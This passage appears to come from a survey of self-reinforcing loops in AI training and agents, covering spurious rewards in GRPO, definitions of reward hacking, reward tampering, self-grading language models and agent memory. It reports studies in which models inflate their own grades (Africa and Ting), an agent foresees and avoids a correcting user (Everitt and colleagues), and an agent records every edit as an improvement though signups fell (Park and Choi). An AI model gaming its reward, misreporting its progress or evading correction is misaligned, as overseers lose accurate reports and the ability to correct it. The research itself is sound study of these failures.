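Shao and colleagues propose that *clipping* in GRPO turns this noise into a push towards familiar behaviour. Clipping limits how far an update can change a probability, commonly to about 20 percent. A fragment with a probability of 2 percent reaches that limit at 2.4 percent, but one at 90 percent never can, because its probability would have to rise to 108 percent. Clipping therefore cuts short some of the rise that lucky coin tosses give to rare fragments, but not the rise they give to common ones.

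Before the new training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 percent of its MATH-500 solutions, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It was right 60.9 percent of the time with code and 28 percent without. Training with random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to 95.6 percent. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift would have raised overall accuracy by about 10 percentage points, roughly half of the gain.

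They also tested the effect of code without any training, by making the model begin each solution with "Let's solve this using Python." Its accuracy rose from 49.4 to 64.4 percent, while the same sentence reduced the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2 percent. This is good evidence that code was part of the cause, and it helps explain why amplifying a habit helps one model and harms another.

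The evidence for clipping is weaker. Without clipping, random rewards produced no reliable improvement, but the runs varied widely and some still reached high accuracy by chance. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues nevertheless attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, and add that such gains may not reflect any real increase in ability.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue instead, in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, that Qwen models had already been trained on the test problems. Given the first 60 percent of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 percent of cases, and it answered 53.6 percent of these incomplete problems correctly. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On a newer set of problems, Qwen's figures fell to 0 and 2 percent. On this account, training with random rewards makes the model better at retrieving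 answers it has memorised.

Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. But the new problems were long calculations rather than varied maths problems, so random rewards may have failed because the questions were unfamiliar or because the task was different. Shao and colleagues had found that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in well-known problems, which memorised answers alone wouldn't explain.

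Part of the gain may reflect a poor baseline measurement. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much better without the standard chat formatting, and that training with random rewards largely brought it up to that level. The post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a meaningless prompt added 19.4 points on MATH-500 with no training at all. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat a standard prompt, which requires no training, before anyone credits it with improving reasoning.

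Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both clipping and memorisation as explanations. When they repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards often improved the model without clipping and could make it worse with clipping. Clipping affected no more than 0.2 percent of fragments, and they calculate that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as the part that clipping changed. The unclipped runs are stronger evidence than this ratio, because the rest of the update averages out to zero under random rewards, while a small but consistent push from clipping could still build up.

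Chen and colleagues base their case against memorisation partly on a Llama model that had learned from a stronger model's reasoning. Random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps of unclipped training, which then became unstable. But they acknowledge that both the underlying Llama model and its teacher show signs of having seen MATH-500. A smaller Qwen model, which may also have seen it, did not make similar gains. Exposure to the test therefore isn't enough to produce the effect, but these results don't show that the effect occurs without exposure.

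Chen and colleagues explain the differences by the strength of the model. If $n$ of $G$ rollouts are correct, random rewards cost the correct ones an average of

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

compared with a perfect verifier. With 16 rollouts, this is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. A strong model therefore has less to lose. But the formula also gives 1.75 when only two rollouts are correct, so it doesn't by itself favour strong models over very weak ones. And a smaller loss of useful signal isn't a reason to improve.

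### The same coin tosses for two learners

The most recent experiments directly test the role of the starting model. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took two saved versions of the same OLMo-2 model, one from the end of its general training on web text and one from slightly later, after the developers had begun to add higher-quality and task-focused material. They trained both on exactly the same rollouts and random rewards, with 16 runs for each combination, and then tested them on newly generated maths problems.

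| Version that wrote the rollouts | Version trained on them | Starting accuracy | Average gain | Final accuracy of the best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

In each comparison, both versions had the same number of correct rollouts that happened to win a reward, so such luck can't explain why the later version gained more. Memorised answers can't fully explain it either, because the problems were new, although the later version may have seen more problems of this kind.

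Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random text. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, one version's score rose from 20.5 percent to 68.5 percent in its best run. Without the instruction, no score exceeded 23 percent. The model had no problem to solve in either case, so the training must have reinforced something that the instruction prompted, perhaps a way of setting out an answer.

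They describe their results in terms of *reachability*, the performance a model can attain from its present state with a given kind and amount of training. Early versions of OLMo-2 barely improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards but not with random ones, and only the latest could make large gains from random rewards. Considering reachability makes the amplification view easier to test. Otherwise, someone could attribute any improvement to a hidden ability after the fact, and no result would count against the view.

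However, random rewards are less effective than the best runs suggest. Identifying the run that reached 80 percent requires correct answers, so selecting it adds information that the rewards lacked. The average gain for the same combination was 4.5 points.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of research on unreliable rewards, considers the dispute open because the experiments differ in their prompts, models and use of clipping. The explanations are also compatible. A model could have memorised some solutions, learned a useful way of working on others, and become more likely to use both through a side effect of the algorithm. In all of these explanations, the improvement comes from the model's earlier training, which supports He, Zuo and colleagues on where the gains come from, although amplifying existing abilities can still be useful.

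### When one model prepares the next model's data

Amplification could also continue from one model to its successor, as Quintin Pope describes in a post on work with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler. Suppose developers ask a model to filter the next model's training data by removing texts it judges factually implausible. If the model has a slight bias against some group of people, it will tend to keep hostile texts about them and remove favourable ones. The next model learns from the skewed data, becomes more biased and filters its successor's data more severely.

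Pope argues that any mild preference could grow in this way, including a belief, a political attitude or a taste in writing. A model that rates one style especially highly might rewrite everything in that style, which would leave its successor fewer alternatives to learn from. Pope suggests that an early version of ChatGPT, which tended to write all its poems in one style, may show a similar loop.

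How far opinions drift depends heavily on which texts each model filters. Suppose half the texts support some opinion, and the filter keeps 90 percent of those and 80 percent of the rest. Each round multiplies the odds of the favoured opinion by 1.125. If every model filters only what the previous one kept, the favoured share reaches 76 percent after ten rounds and 91 percent after twenty. If every model instead filters the original human texts with the same slight bias, the share stays at 53 percent. Returning to the original texts limits drift in the same way as a fixed reference policy does in the odds calculation. Pope expects each model to filter more severely than the last, in which case the original texts wouldn't stop the drift completely.

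Pope presents this as a risk to investigate, not as a measured effect, and notes that related loops can be useful. For example, models that label some of their own training data have become better at classifying and translating text. Pope recommends keeping a strong connection to human writing and tracking how behaviour changes between models. One proposed method is to collect many conversations from an original model and a retrained one, group them by content and compare each model's share of each group. If 90 percent of the favourable remarks about geese came from the retrained model, retraining probably made that model more favourable towards geese.

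Repeating this comparison over several generations could show whether a preference keeps growing or levels off. The coin-toss experiments suggest a control. Alongside the models that filter their successors' data, researchers could train a second series on data from which the same amount of text had been removed at random. If a preference grew equally in both series, the models' own choices couldn't be the cause.

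## Whether these loops are a form of reward hacking

Researchers disagree about what counts as reward hacking, so whether a loop qualifies depends on the definition. A model that answers 1 to every maths problem and gets full marks from its own votes looks like an obvious case. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training* uses the term for the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy. The imaginary racing boat that circles in a lagoon and never wins is harder to classify, because circling earns it no reward.

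### A formal definition

The first formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A proxy reward is *hackable* if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)<J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi)>J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

where $J$ is the average reward that a policy earns. Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ would raise the proxy and lower the true reward.

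"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a true reward of 1 for each clean room. If the proxy counts only the attic, and the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to just the attic, the proxy rises from 0 to 1 while the true reward falls from 2 to 1. A proxy that counts both the attic and the bedroom is safe, provided the robot's policy is a fixed list of rooms.

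Learning agents usually choose at random, though, which makes the second proxy hackable too. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen gets a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. If it switches to cleaning only the attic half the time and nothing the rest of the time, both rewards average 0.5, so the proxy has gone up while the true reward has gone down.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If an agent may use any stochastic policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Almost every imperfect proxy is therefore hackable. They concede that the definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy may never be hacked, because the definition requires only that some change of policy would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward, not that training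 would ever make that change.

### Majority votes under the definition

Suppose a model gives the right answer to each problem in 60 percent of its rollouts. With enough votes, the majority answer is always right, so the model's average majority-vote reward is 0.6 and its accuracy is 60 percent. A second model always answers 1, so its rollouts always agree and its reward is 1. If the right answers are spread evenly over the whole numbers from 0 to 999, its accuracy is 0.1 percent. Majority-vote reward is therefore hackable, because switching from the first model to the second raises the proxy reward and lowers accuracy.

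However, the definition compares fixed reward functions, which give the same output the same reward whichever model wrote it. Majority-vote reward depends on the model's own votes. On a problem whose answer is 42, the answer 1 gets no reward under the first model's votes and full reward under the second's.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose a rival definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies*, objecting that Skalse and colleagues demand too much of a proxy. Designers usually choose a proxy because it correlates with what they want under some familiar pattern of behaviour, which Laidlaw and colleagues call the *base policy*. For example, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes when people drive normally. On their definition, reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy.

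If the 60 percent model is the base policy, the reward from its votes correlates perfectly with correctness, since every right rollout gets 1 and every wrong one gets 0. A fixed reward with that correlation would be safe if the base policy could produce every possible output, because the proxy and the true reward would then rank all policies identically. Training on majority-vote reward can still collapse from this starting point because the answer key changes with the model. This may be why SRT's developers found training much more stable when they stored the votes in advance.

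The two definitions can also give different results for the same training run. Suppose the reward rises throughout while accuracy goes from 60 percent to 80 and then back to 70. The fall from 80 to 70 counts as reward hacking under Skalse and colleagues' definition, but not under Laidlaw and colleagues', because the model is still more accurate than when it started. If accuracy stayed at 60 percent while the reward rose, neither definition would apply, although many people would call that reward hacking.

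### How a mostly correct model can collapse

A worse policy can earn a higher reward, but that alone doesn't explain why training would move towards it. If each problem were learned separately, the 60 percent model would become more confident in its correct answers. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation based on the parameters that problems share.

In Ding's model, there are $N$ problems, each with the same two possible answers, and half of the problems favour each answer. Some parameters affect only one problem, while a shared parameter pushes every problem towards the same answer. If $z_i$ is the log-odds of one of the two answers on problem $i$, it changes on average at the rate

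$$\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared parameter and $\langle F\rangle$ is the average of $F$ over all problems. With three votes per problem, $F=p(1-p)(2p-1)$, where $p$ is the probability of that answer. The first term makes the model surer of whichever answer it already prefers on that problem. It shrinks as $N$ grows because each problem gets a smaller share of the training. The second term doesn't shrink, because the shared parameter learns from every problem.

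At first, the pushes from the two halves of the problems cancel out. Chance differences in sampling then create a slight bias toward one answer, which grows as long as the model gives its preferred answers less than about 79 percent probability. With more problems, the model takes longer to settle on an answer to each one, so the bias has more time to grow. Eventually it can reverse the answers on half the problems, so that the model gives the same answer to all of them.

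In Ding's simulations, collapse begins when $\lambda^2N\ln(F^*/F)$ reaches about 2.6. Here $F$ is taken at its starting value, and $F^*\approx0.096$ is its maximum. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and each preferred answer starts at 60 percent, the threshold is about 370 problems. Starting at 70 percent raises it to about 1,900, and above 79 percent a small tilt fades regardless of the number of problems. This fits the earlier finding that a model collapsed when it trained on 512 or more problems but not on 128 or fewer.

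Ding also tested the explanation in a small Transformer, the type of network that language models use. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back. This is good evidence for the cause in that network, but the theory's predictions for individual runs, made from the initial network, were right no more often than always predicting collapse. Rewarding the model for using all the answers evenly didn't preserve its accuracy, because the problems began to move together in another pattern.

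### When the reward is correct

A sampling loop can occur even when the reward is correct. Suppose a policy is stuck on A in the earlier example, and the rewards of 0.5 for A and 1.0 for B are also the true rewards. No change of policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, because the two are the same function. This case is therefore not reward hacking under Skalse and colleagues' definition, however entrenched the policy is.

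The racing boat can illustrate either reward hacking or entrenchment. In the real game, circling scores points, and Skalse and colleagues list this behavior among their examples of reward hacking. In the altered game, which rewards only winning, the circling boat is entrenched but isn't hacking the reward.

| Loop | Source of reward | Visible symptom | Effect of more optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
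| Sampling | Outside the agent, and possibly correct | Reward and true result both stay flat, below what the agent could earn | Usually helps, but can be very slow |
| Self-reward | The agent's own outputs or judgements | Reward rises while the true result stays flat or falls | Often helps at first, then harms |
| Memory | A stored record of past success | Recorded successes accumulate while results stay flat or fall | No training takes place, so more repetitions only add to the record |

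Checking for a self-reward loop requires a separate measure of accuracy, because the reward looks excellent. The existing reward, if it is correct, is enough to check for entrenchment, but the tester has to make the agent try other strategies. Flat reward and accuracy curves could also come from an agent that has already found the best strategy.

Entrenchment can also keep an agent from discovering a flaw in its reward. If a verifier accepts a meaningless answer, the flaw does no harm until the model explores and finds that answer. Skalse and colleagues mention Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot that researchers had studied for years. Better optimisation produced a cartwheeling movement that scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator. Extra exploration therefore helps an entrenched agent only to the extent that its reward is sound.

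A memory loop fits the definition of reward hacking less well because it doesn't raise a training reward. It resembles reward hacking if someone uses the record to measure quality. For example, the cook's ticks accumulate even though the long rest doesn't improve the bread.

### Popular advertisements

Amodei and colleagues discuss a loop that shares features with both sampling and self-reward. An algorithm displays popular advertisements in larger type, so people notice and click on them more. A brief burst of popularity can give an advertisement a permanent lead.

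For example, suppose a page shows two advertisements, X and Y, to every visitor. If both were in the same size type, 2 percent of visitors would click on X and 3 percent on Y, because more of them find Y useful. Larger type doubles the click rate of either advertisement. X happens to get more clicks on the first day, so the algorithm enlarges its type. Now 4 percent of visitors click on X and 3 percent on Y, so X keeps the larger type.

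Amodei and colleagues list this under reward hacking because the designers wanted clicks to show which advertisements were useful, and the algorithm's own choices distort that measure. They treat it as a special case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people make it a target. Here the measure becomes unreliable because part of it amplifies itself. Real people click on X, but their clicks aren't independent evidence that X is useful, since the algorithm partly controls how many X gets.

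Under the formal definition, whether this loop is reward hacking depends on which number is the proxy. If each advertisement's click count is the proxy for its usefulness, X's count has doubled while its usefulness hasn't changed. But if the algorithm's reward is the total number of clicks, it currently gets 7 per 100 visitors and would get 8 by enlarging Y instead. The switch would improve both the reward and the choice of advertisement, so by that measure the algorithm is entrenched rather than reward hacking.

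The argument depends on the larger type. If the algorithm showed X more often at the same size and compared clicks per viewing, its figures for both advertisements would be accurate on average. The only problem would be that it rarely tested Y, which would make this an ordinary sampling loop.

### Whether the fault lies with the designer

One might object that a model that collapses under majority-vote reward has done what it was trained to do, since the designers rewarded agreement and its answers now agree perfectly. On this view, the learning worked as it should have, but the designers specified the wrong reward.

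"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) classifies accidents by where the process went wrong. It places reward hacking among the cases where the designer chose the wrong objective, so that even perfect learning from unlimited data could lead to harm. Another group covers cases where the objective was correct but the agent learned from too little data or badly chosen data. Sampling loops fit better in this second group, since an agent that knew the true rewards of A and B would choose B.

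The specification also has less influence on the outcome than the objection implies. Perfect accuracy would also earn full reward, so the objective allows collapse but does not require it. Ding's small Transformer collapsed only when it had the shared direction, although the reward rule was the same with and without it. The outcome therefore depended on how the network learned as well as on what the designers rewarded.

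Amodei and colleagues argue that bad objectives come from general causes, such as goals that an agent can observe only in part, and not just from individual lapses, so careful design may not prevent them. Advising developers to reward correctness identifies what the specification is missing, but it doesn't help them supply it if they don't know the correct answers.

### Altering the reward process

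An agent can also interfere with the process that produces its reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) call this *reward tampering* and distinguish it from gaming a reward function that the agent leaves intact. The boat that circles for points is an example of such gaming. An agent can tamper with the reward function itself or with the information that the function receives, as a cleaning robot does when it covers its own camera.

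Their main example is a grid in which an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. The observed reward is

$$R=\theta_D D+\theta_K K$$

where $D$ and $K$ are the numbers of diamonds and rocks there. The designers want $\theta_D=1$ and $\theta_K=-1$, but the agent can change both numbers by walking over certain squares. An agent that maximises observed reward sets both to 1 and collects everything. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, it receives 2, while the intended reward is 0.

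One proposed remedy is to make the agent judge its plans by its present reward function, so that it gains nothing from future changes to that function. In a version of the example, the function wrongly rewards rocks until the agent visits a user who corrects it. If the agent foresees that the correction will change its later actions, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, because it judges the correction by the mistaken function. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that ignores this change in its later actions when planning has no reason to avoid the user, and collects diamonds as intended.

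Skalse and colleagues regard tampering as a special case of reward hacking and consider the boundary imprecise. With majority-vote reward, for example, a collapsing model changes the answer key, but only by answering the questions, and the rule for counting votes stays the same. Under the definition Everitt and colleagues use, whether this is tampering depends on what the designers assumed the agent could not influence. But they are concerned with agents that have a reason to tamper, whereas a majority-vote loop can change the key without the model planning to.

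The connection is more direct when a model grades itself. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to complete a task and then grade their own work between 0 and 1. They use *wireheading* to mean manipulating the measurement that produces the reward. If the grade is the reward, a model whose honest grade would be 0.2 gains 0.8 by giving itself a 1, without improving its work.

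When Llama-3.1-8B wrote one-sentence news summaries under this rule, its reward rose to about 0.95, but its accuracy, measured by overlap with reference summaries, was only about 0.05. Accuracy was about 0.20 when an outside measure set the reward and the model didn't grade itself. When the model graded itself but the grade didn't affect its reward, its grades exceeded its accuracy by about 0.55 on average, compared with 0.92 when the grades set the reward. Much of the inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence, and the rest came from letting the model's grades set its reward.

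Mistral-7B still got about 75 percent of simple arithmetic problems right while overrating itself, so inflated grades didn't always replace useful work. Africa and Ting tested only two models on three short tasks, and the size of the effect may not carry over to larger models. Majority-vote experiments usually combine self-assessment with control over the reward. Africa and Ting's comparison separates them, because the model made the same kind of self-assessment whether or not it controlled the reward.

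## Agents that grade and remember their own work

Africa and Ting's models inflated their grades most when training rewarded high ones. An agent can also come to rely on its own grades without training. A language-model agent's network keeps nothing between runs, so developers often give the agent an external memory, such as a folder of notes. After each task, the agent grades its attempt and stores the attempt with the grade. When a similar task comes up, a search finds the stored attempt and adds it to the prompt as a precedent.

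Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, write the agent's attempt at its $k$th task as

$$e_k \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tau_k, C_k)$$

where $\tau_k$ is the task and $C_k$ is the material retrieved from memory. The network's weights $\theta$ stay fixed, but earlier attempts determine what $C_k$ contains.

Suppose a customer-service agent approves a refund without checking the receipt and records that this worked well. It retrieves that note when it handles the next request, skips the receipt again, and adds a second note. After ten requests, it has ten notes in favor of the shortcut. The first note led to the other nine, and nobody has compared any of the refunds with a receipt, so the notes are weaker evidence than they appear to be. Deleting the first note would no longer make much difference, because the other nine would remain.

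A memory loop like this can start after a single task. It is easier to repair than a habit trained into a network because a person can read and erase the notes.

### Essays that impress their own judge

The idea that a model can hack a reward without any training goes back to two papers. In one (Pan and colleagues, 2024), a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to make them more engaging, and the tweets also became more toxic. The other, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), uses 23 college application essays written by people. The same model played both author and judge. The judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, the author rewrote it, and they repeated this five times.

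Three people graded each version of an essay without seeing the other versions. Another copy of the model also graded each version separately, with no access to the conversation between author and judge.

With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose and then levelled off, while the human scores stalled and then fell for the last version. The separate copy's scores stayed close to the human ones. The same network therefore scored the same essay differently depending on whether the network had seen the revisions. Grammar and punctuation were the only criteria on which the human scores also improved steadily.

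Pan and colleagues suspect that the author and judge share blind spots because they are the same model. This can't be the whole explanation, because the separate copy had the same blind spots and its scores still agreed with the humans' scores. The conversation itself also seems to matter. The scores diverged clearly from human judgement when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier versions, but the gap wasn't statistically significant when one saw more than the other. But each combination covered only 23 essays, so the test could easily have missed a real gap.

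GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and the human graders eventually saw its essays improve. Both models are old, so these results are weak evidence of how large the effect would be today. It is also unclear whether a judge with no access to the conversation would stay accurate if the author revised essays to get higher scores from it, because in this experiment the separate copy graded the essays but never influenced them.

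### Copying past work, mistakes included

A memory that lasts across tasks can carry a mistake from one task to the next. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025), three agents running on GPT-4o-mini worked through long series of tasks. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, another planned a car's path, and the third identified attacks on a network. For each new task, the agent retrieved one to four earlier examples from memory and used them as a guide. The experiment varied which of each agent's own attempts went into its memory.

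| Attempts added to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The percentages are success rates. Storing every attempt made two of the agents worse than keeping only their original examples, and made almost no difference to the third. Checking attempts against the correct answers, which stands in for a careful human reviewer, gave the best results for all three agents. Filtering attempts by a language model's approval was less reliable. It nearly doubled accuracy on hospital records but made the driving agent worse than keeping only its original examples.

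Judging by the size of the hospital agent's memory, the language model approved about 1,780 of 2,392 attempts. The agent answered only about 750 questions correctly, so more than half of the approved attempts must have been wrong. Even with these errors in memory, the agent did much better than with its original examples, perhaps because code that gives a wrong answer can still contain useful steps.

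Xiong and colleagues call the underlying tendency *experience-following*. The more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the old output. Some of this resemblance reflects competence, since similar tasks often have similar solutions. Autonomous-driving agents with poorly filtered memories succeeded much less often, even when the retrieved task was very similar to the new one, which is better evidence of harmful copying. If an agent stores a copied mistake, it can retrieve that mistake in later tasks too.

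### Rules that return after deletion

Many agents also store general lessons, such as "search by brand before price". Wang, Panaganti and Zhou describe how a bad lesson could return after it is deleted. While the agent follows the lesson, it stores records of what it did. When it later looks through those records for useful patterns, it sees that it searched by brand first and writes down the same lesson again. They call this *error reproduction*. It can happen even when the recorded outcomes are accurate, because the agent still judges which of its actions caused them and can credit the wrong ones, as the pigeons in Skinner's account did with food.

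As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose keeping the records of attempts and outcomes but not the lessons drawn from them. For each new task, the agent uses the records directly or writes fresh advice from them, which it throws away afterwards. They compared this with a version that stored the advice for later tasks.

| Model and simulated task | No memory | Advice stored | Advice discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
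| Llama-4-Scout, household chores | 29.3% | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, online shopping | 33.3% | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household chores | 70.4% | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, online shopping | 36.0% | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Storing the advice cancelled essentially all the benefit of memory for Llama-4-Scout. Qwen3-Coder-Next still gained a lot from memory when it stored its advice, but less than it could have.

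The comparison doesn't show that error reproduction caused the difference. Stored advice can also do harm directly, by turning up in tasks it doesn't suit. Wang and colleagues found statistical associations between earlier lessons and later ones but don't claim to have shown cause and effect. Discarding the advice also leaves part of the loop in place, because the records still include what the agent did while following bad advice.

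### When breaking a rule pays

An agent can also drift from its instructions when it remembers being rewarded for ignoring them. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with models trained to follow a rule, some through GRPO and others through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

The first version of the paper includes a simple role-playing test. For example, a model plays a baker who is supposed to buy flour only from Store A, although Store B is cheaper. The test has 64 prompts and runs for six rounds. In each round, the model sees its earlier choices and their rewards, and breaking the rule always earns a higher reward.

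| Model | Followed the rule in round 1 | Followed the rule in round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.0% | 26.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with DPO | 81.2% | 54.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO | 92.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-8B with DPO | 70.3% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3-8B with GRPO | 76.6% | 53.1% |

Every model followed the rule less often by the end of the six rounds, but each trained model still followed it more often than its untrained counterpart.

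The revised paper focuses on two other settings. In one, a single agent, based on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, solves problems either by running Python code or by reasoning alone. It receives a reward of 1.2 for a correct answer, with a penalty of 0.7 for using code or 0.2 for reasoning. The agent practises on easy problems and then faces a hard one, and the experiment measures how often it uses code and how often it is right.

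On an easy problem that the agent can solve either way, it gets a reward of 0.5 if it uses code and 1.0 if it uses reasoning, so its memory that code wasn't worth using is accurate. On a hard problem, code increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 42 percentage points. An agent that stops using code may be overgeneralising from easy problems, but it may also be maximising its reward, as it was prompted to do.

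An earlier form of this test used Qwen3-8B. Over four rounds, the share of problems on which the models used code fell from 8 percent to 2 percent or less. The GRPO-trained model's accuracy on hard problems rose from 83 to 92 percent, then fell to 54. Han and colleagues attribute the fall partly to the decline in code use, but the model had used code on only 8 percent of problems to begin with, so this can't explain most of the fall. They also suggest that a prompt full of easy problems may have encouraged shallow reasoning.

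The other setting is a group collusion game in which eight agents choose whether to put money into a shared pool. Those trained with DPO or GRPO have learned not to. If enough agents contribute, everyone's capital grows by, say, 20 percent. If too few do, the contributors lose 20 percent and the others keep what they have. All the agents see the results before choosing again.

In one game that needed four contributors, five agents contributed in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When the game needed more contributors, early attempts tended to fail, and collusion often fell almost to zero by the third round. So the same kind of memory can either erode the trained behaviour or restore it.

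In the successful game, reward alone doesn't explain why two of the three agents who held back in the first round contributed later. All three had already received the full 20 percent, so contributing could help them only if others dropped out. The two switched after seeing that five agents had contributed. They seem to have treated the others' choices as a reason in itself, which is closer to a self-reinforcing loop than the baker's pursuit of cheap flour.

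Results from a bargaining test are more mixed. Eight agents argue over a number, such as a nightclub district's noise limit, with some assigned to push it up and the others to push it down. The test counts how many agents fail to push in their assigned direction over six rounds. These failures increased for the untrained Qwen3-4B-Thinking model and for GPT-4.1-mini but stayed low for the DPO-trained model, so alignment training doesn't always wear off with experience.

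In the flour and Python tests, the environment rewards the agent more for the behaviour the designers don't want. If Store B raised its prices, new entries in the baker's memory would start to favour Store A. The tests show that an agent can drift through memory alone, but not that it will keep strengthening a habit when nothing outside the agent rewards it.

### One agent and three evaluators

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes an agent system whose own verdicts kept it going. The system worked on a consumer web service for about six weeks, in 61 cycles, and judged its work by whether it had produced a new way of analysing the problem. It accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while recorded visits, signups and payments stayed at zero or didn't change. It continued even when it noticed the lack of progress, because that observation could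 also count as new analysis. After the developers introduced an outside check on real results, the agent turned from analysis to releasing changes. Because this is a single case with no comparison, Park and Choi use it only as the reason for a controlled experiment.

In the experiment, an agent edits a web app's signup pages to get as many signups as possible. A simulator calculates the number of signups from whether there is a clear button, the size of the page, the number of steps and the length of the text. The simulator uses the same simulated visitors every time, so random variation can't make a good edit look bad. In each of a run's six cycles, the agent proposes an edit, and an evaluator either accepts it or restores the last accepted version. The agent sees the verdict before it tries again.

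The agent and its tools stay the same, and only the evaluator changes. The first evaluator accepts the agent's claim that the edit is an improvement. The second is a judge, a stronger model that reads the agent's summary, all the files, the changes and its own past verdicts. Its instructions are to demand evidence, reject by default and beware of decorative additions that might reduce signups. The third accepts an edit only if simulated signups rise.

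Park and Choi set three conditions to keep the signup count, which they call the oracle, out of the agent's reach:

- The agent has no write access to the values.
- An independent process produces them, not the agent's own statements.
- Nobody can verify them from the transcript, the record of what the agent wrote and did.

They enforced these conditions by putting the agent and the simulator on unconnected networks. Before every run, they confirmed that the agent couldn't fetch a secret string from the simulator's side. They also searched the agent's output for that string after every cycle and never found it.

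These precautions allow the signup count to serve as external validation. They also hide the count from the judge, which can measure a page's length but not how much that length affects the simulated visitors.

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles across three runs with each evaluator, but signups didn't rise in 30 of those cycles (56 percent).

| Evaluator | Edits accepted | Accepted edits that didn't raise signups | Highest signups | Final signups |
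|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 18 of 18 | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A judge reading the transcript | 9 of 18 | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The signup count | 8 of 18 | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

Signups are averages over three runs, and the original pages had 33.3. The evaluator in the last row can accept an edit only if signups rise, so its zero is guaranteed. The important numbers are those for the mistakes the other two evaluators made.

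In one run where the agent graded itself, it raised signups from 33 to 104 by reducing the number of steps, making the headline clearer and removing email verification. It then added a line about the app's popularity, an email box and a customer quotation. These additions are standard marketing advice, but each lowered signups, which ended at 91. The agent recorded all six changes as improvements.

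The judge did only slightly better than the agent's own claims. It accepted five of the eight edits that raised signups and four of the ten that lowered them. It approved a redesigned top section that lost 23 signups and rejected rewrites that would have gained 15 and 16. At one point, Park and Choi describe the judge's verdicts as effectively unrelated to whether signups rose. Its record was slightly better than that, but 18 verdicts are too few to show how good it was. The 44 percent error rate among accepted edits comes from four mistakes in nine, so a single different verdict would change it noticeably.

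The judge may have been right in one of its apparent mistakes. It rejected the removal of an email verification step because this would inflate the count with unverified signups. The count rose by 7, so the experiment treats the edit as an improvement, but a real business might well agree with the judge. An outside measure can be a poor proxy even when the agent can't tamper with it.

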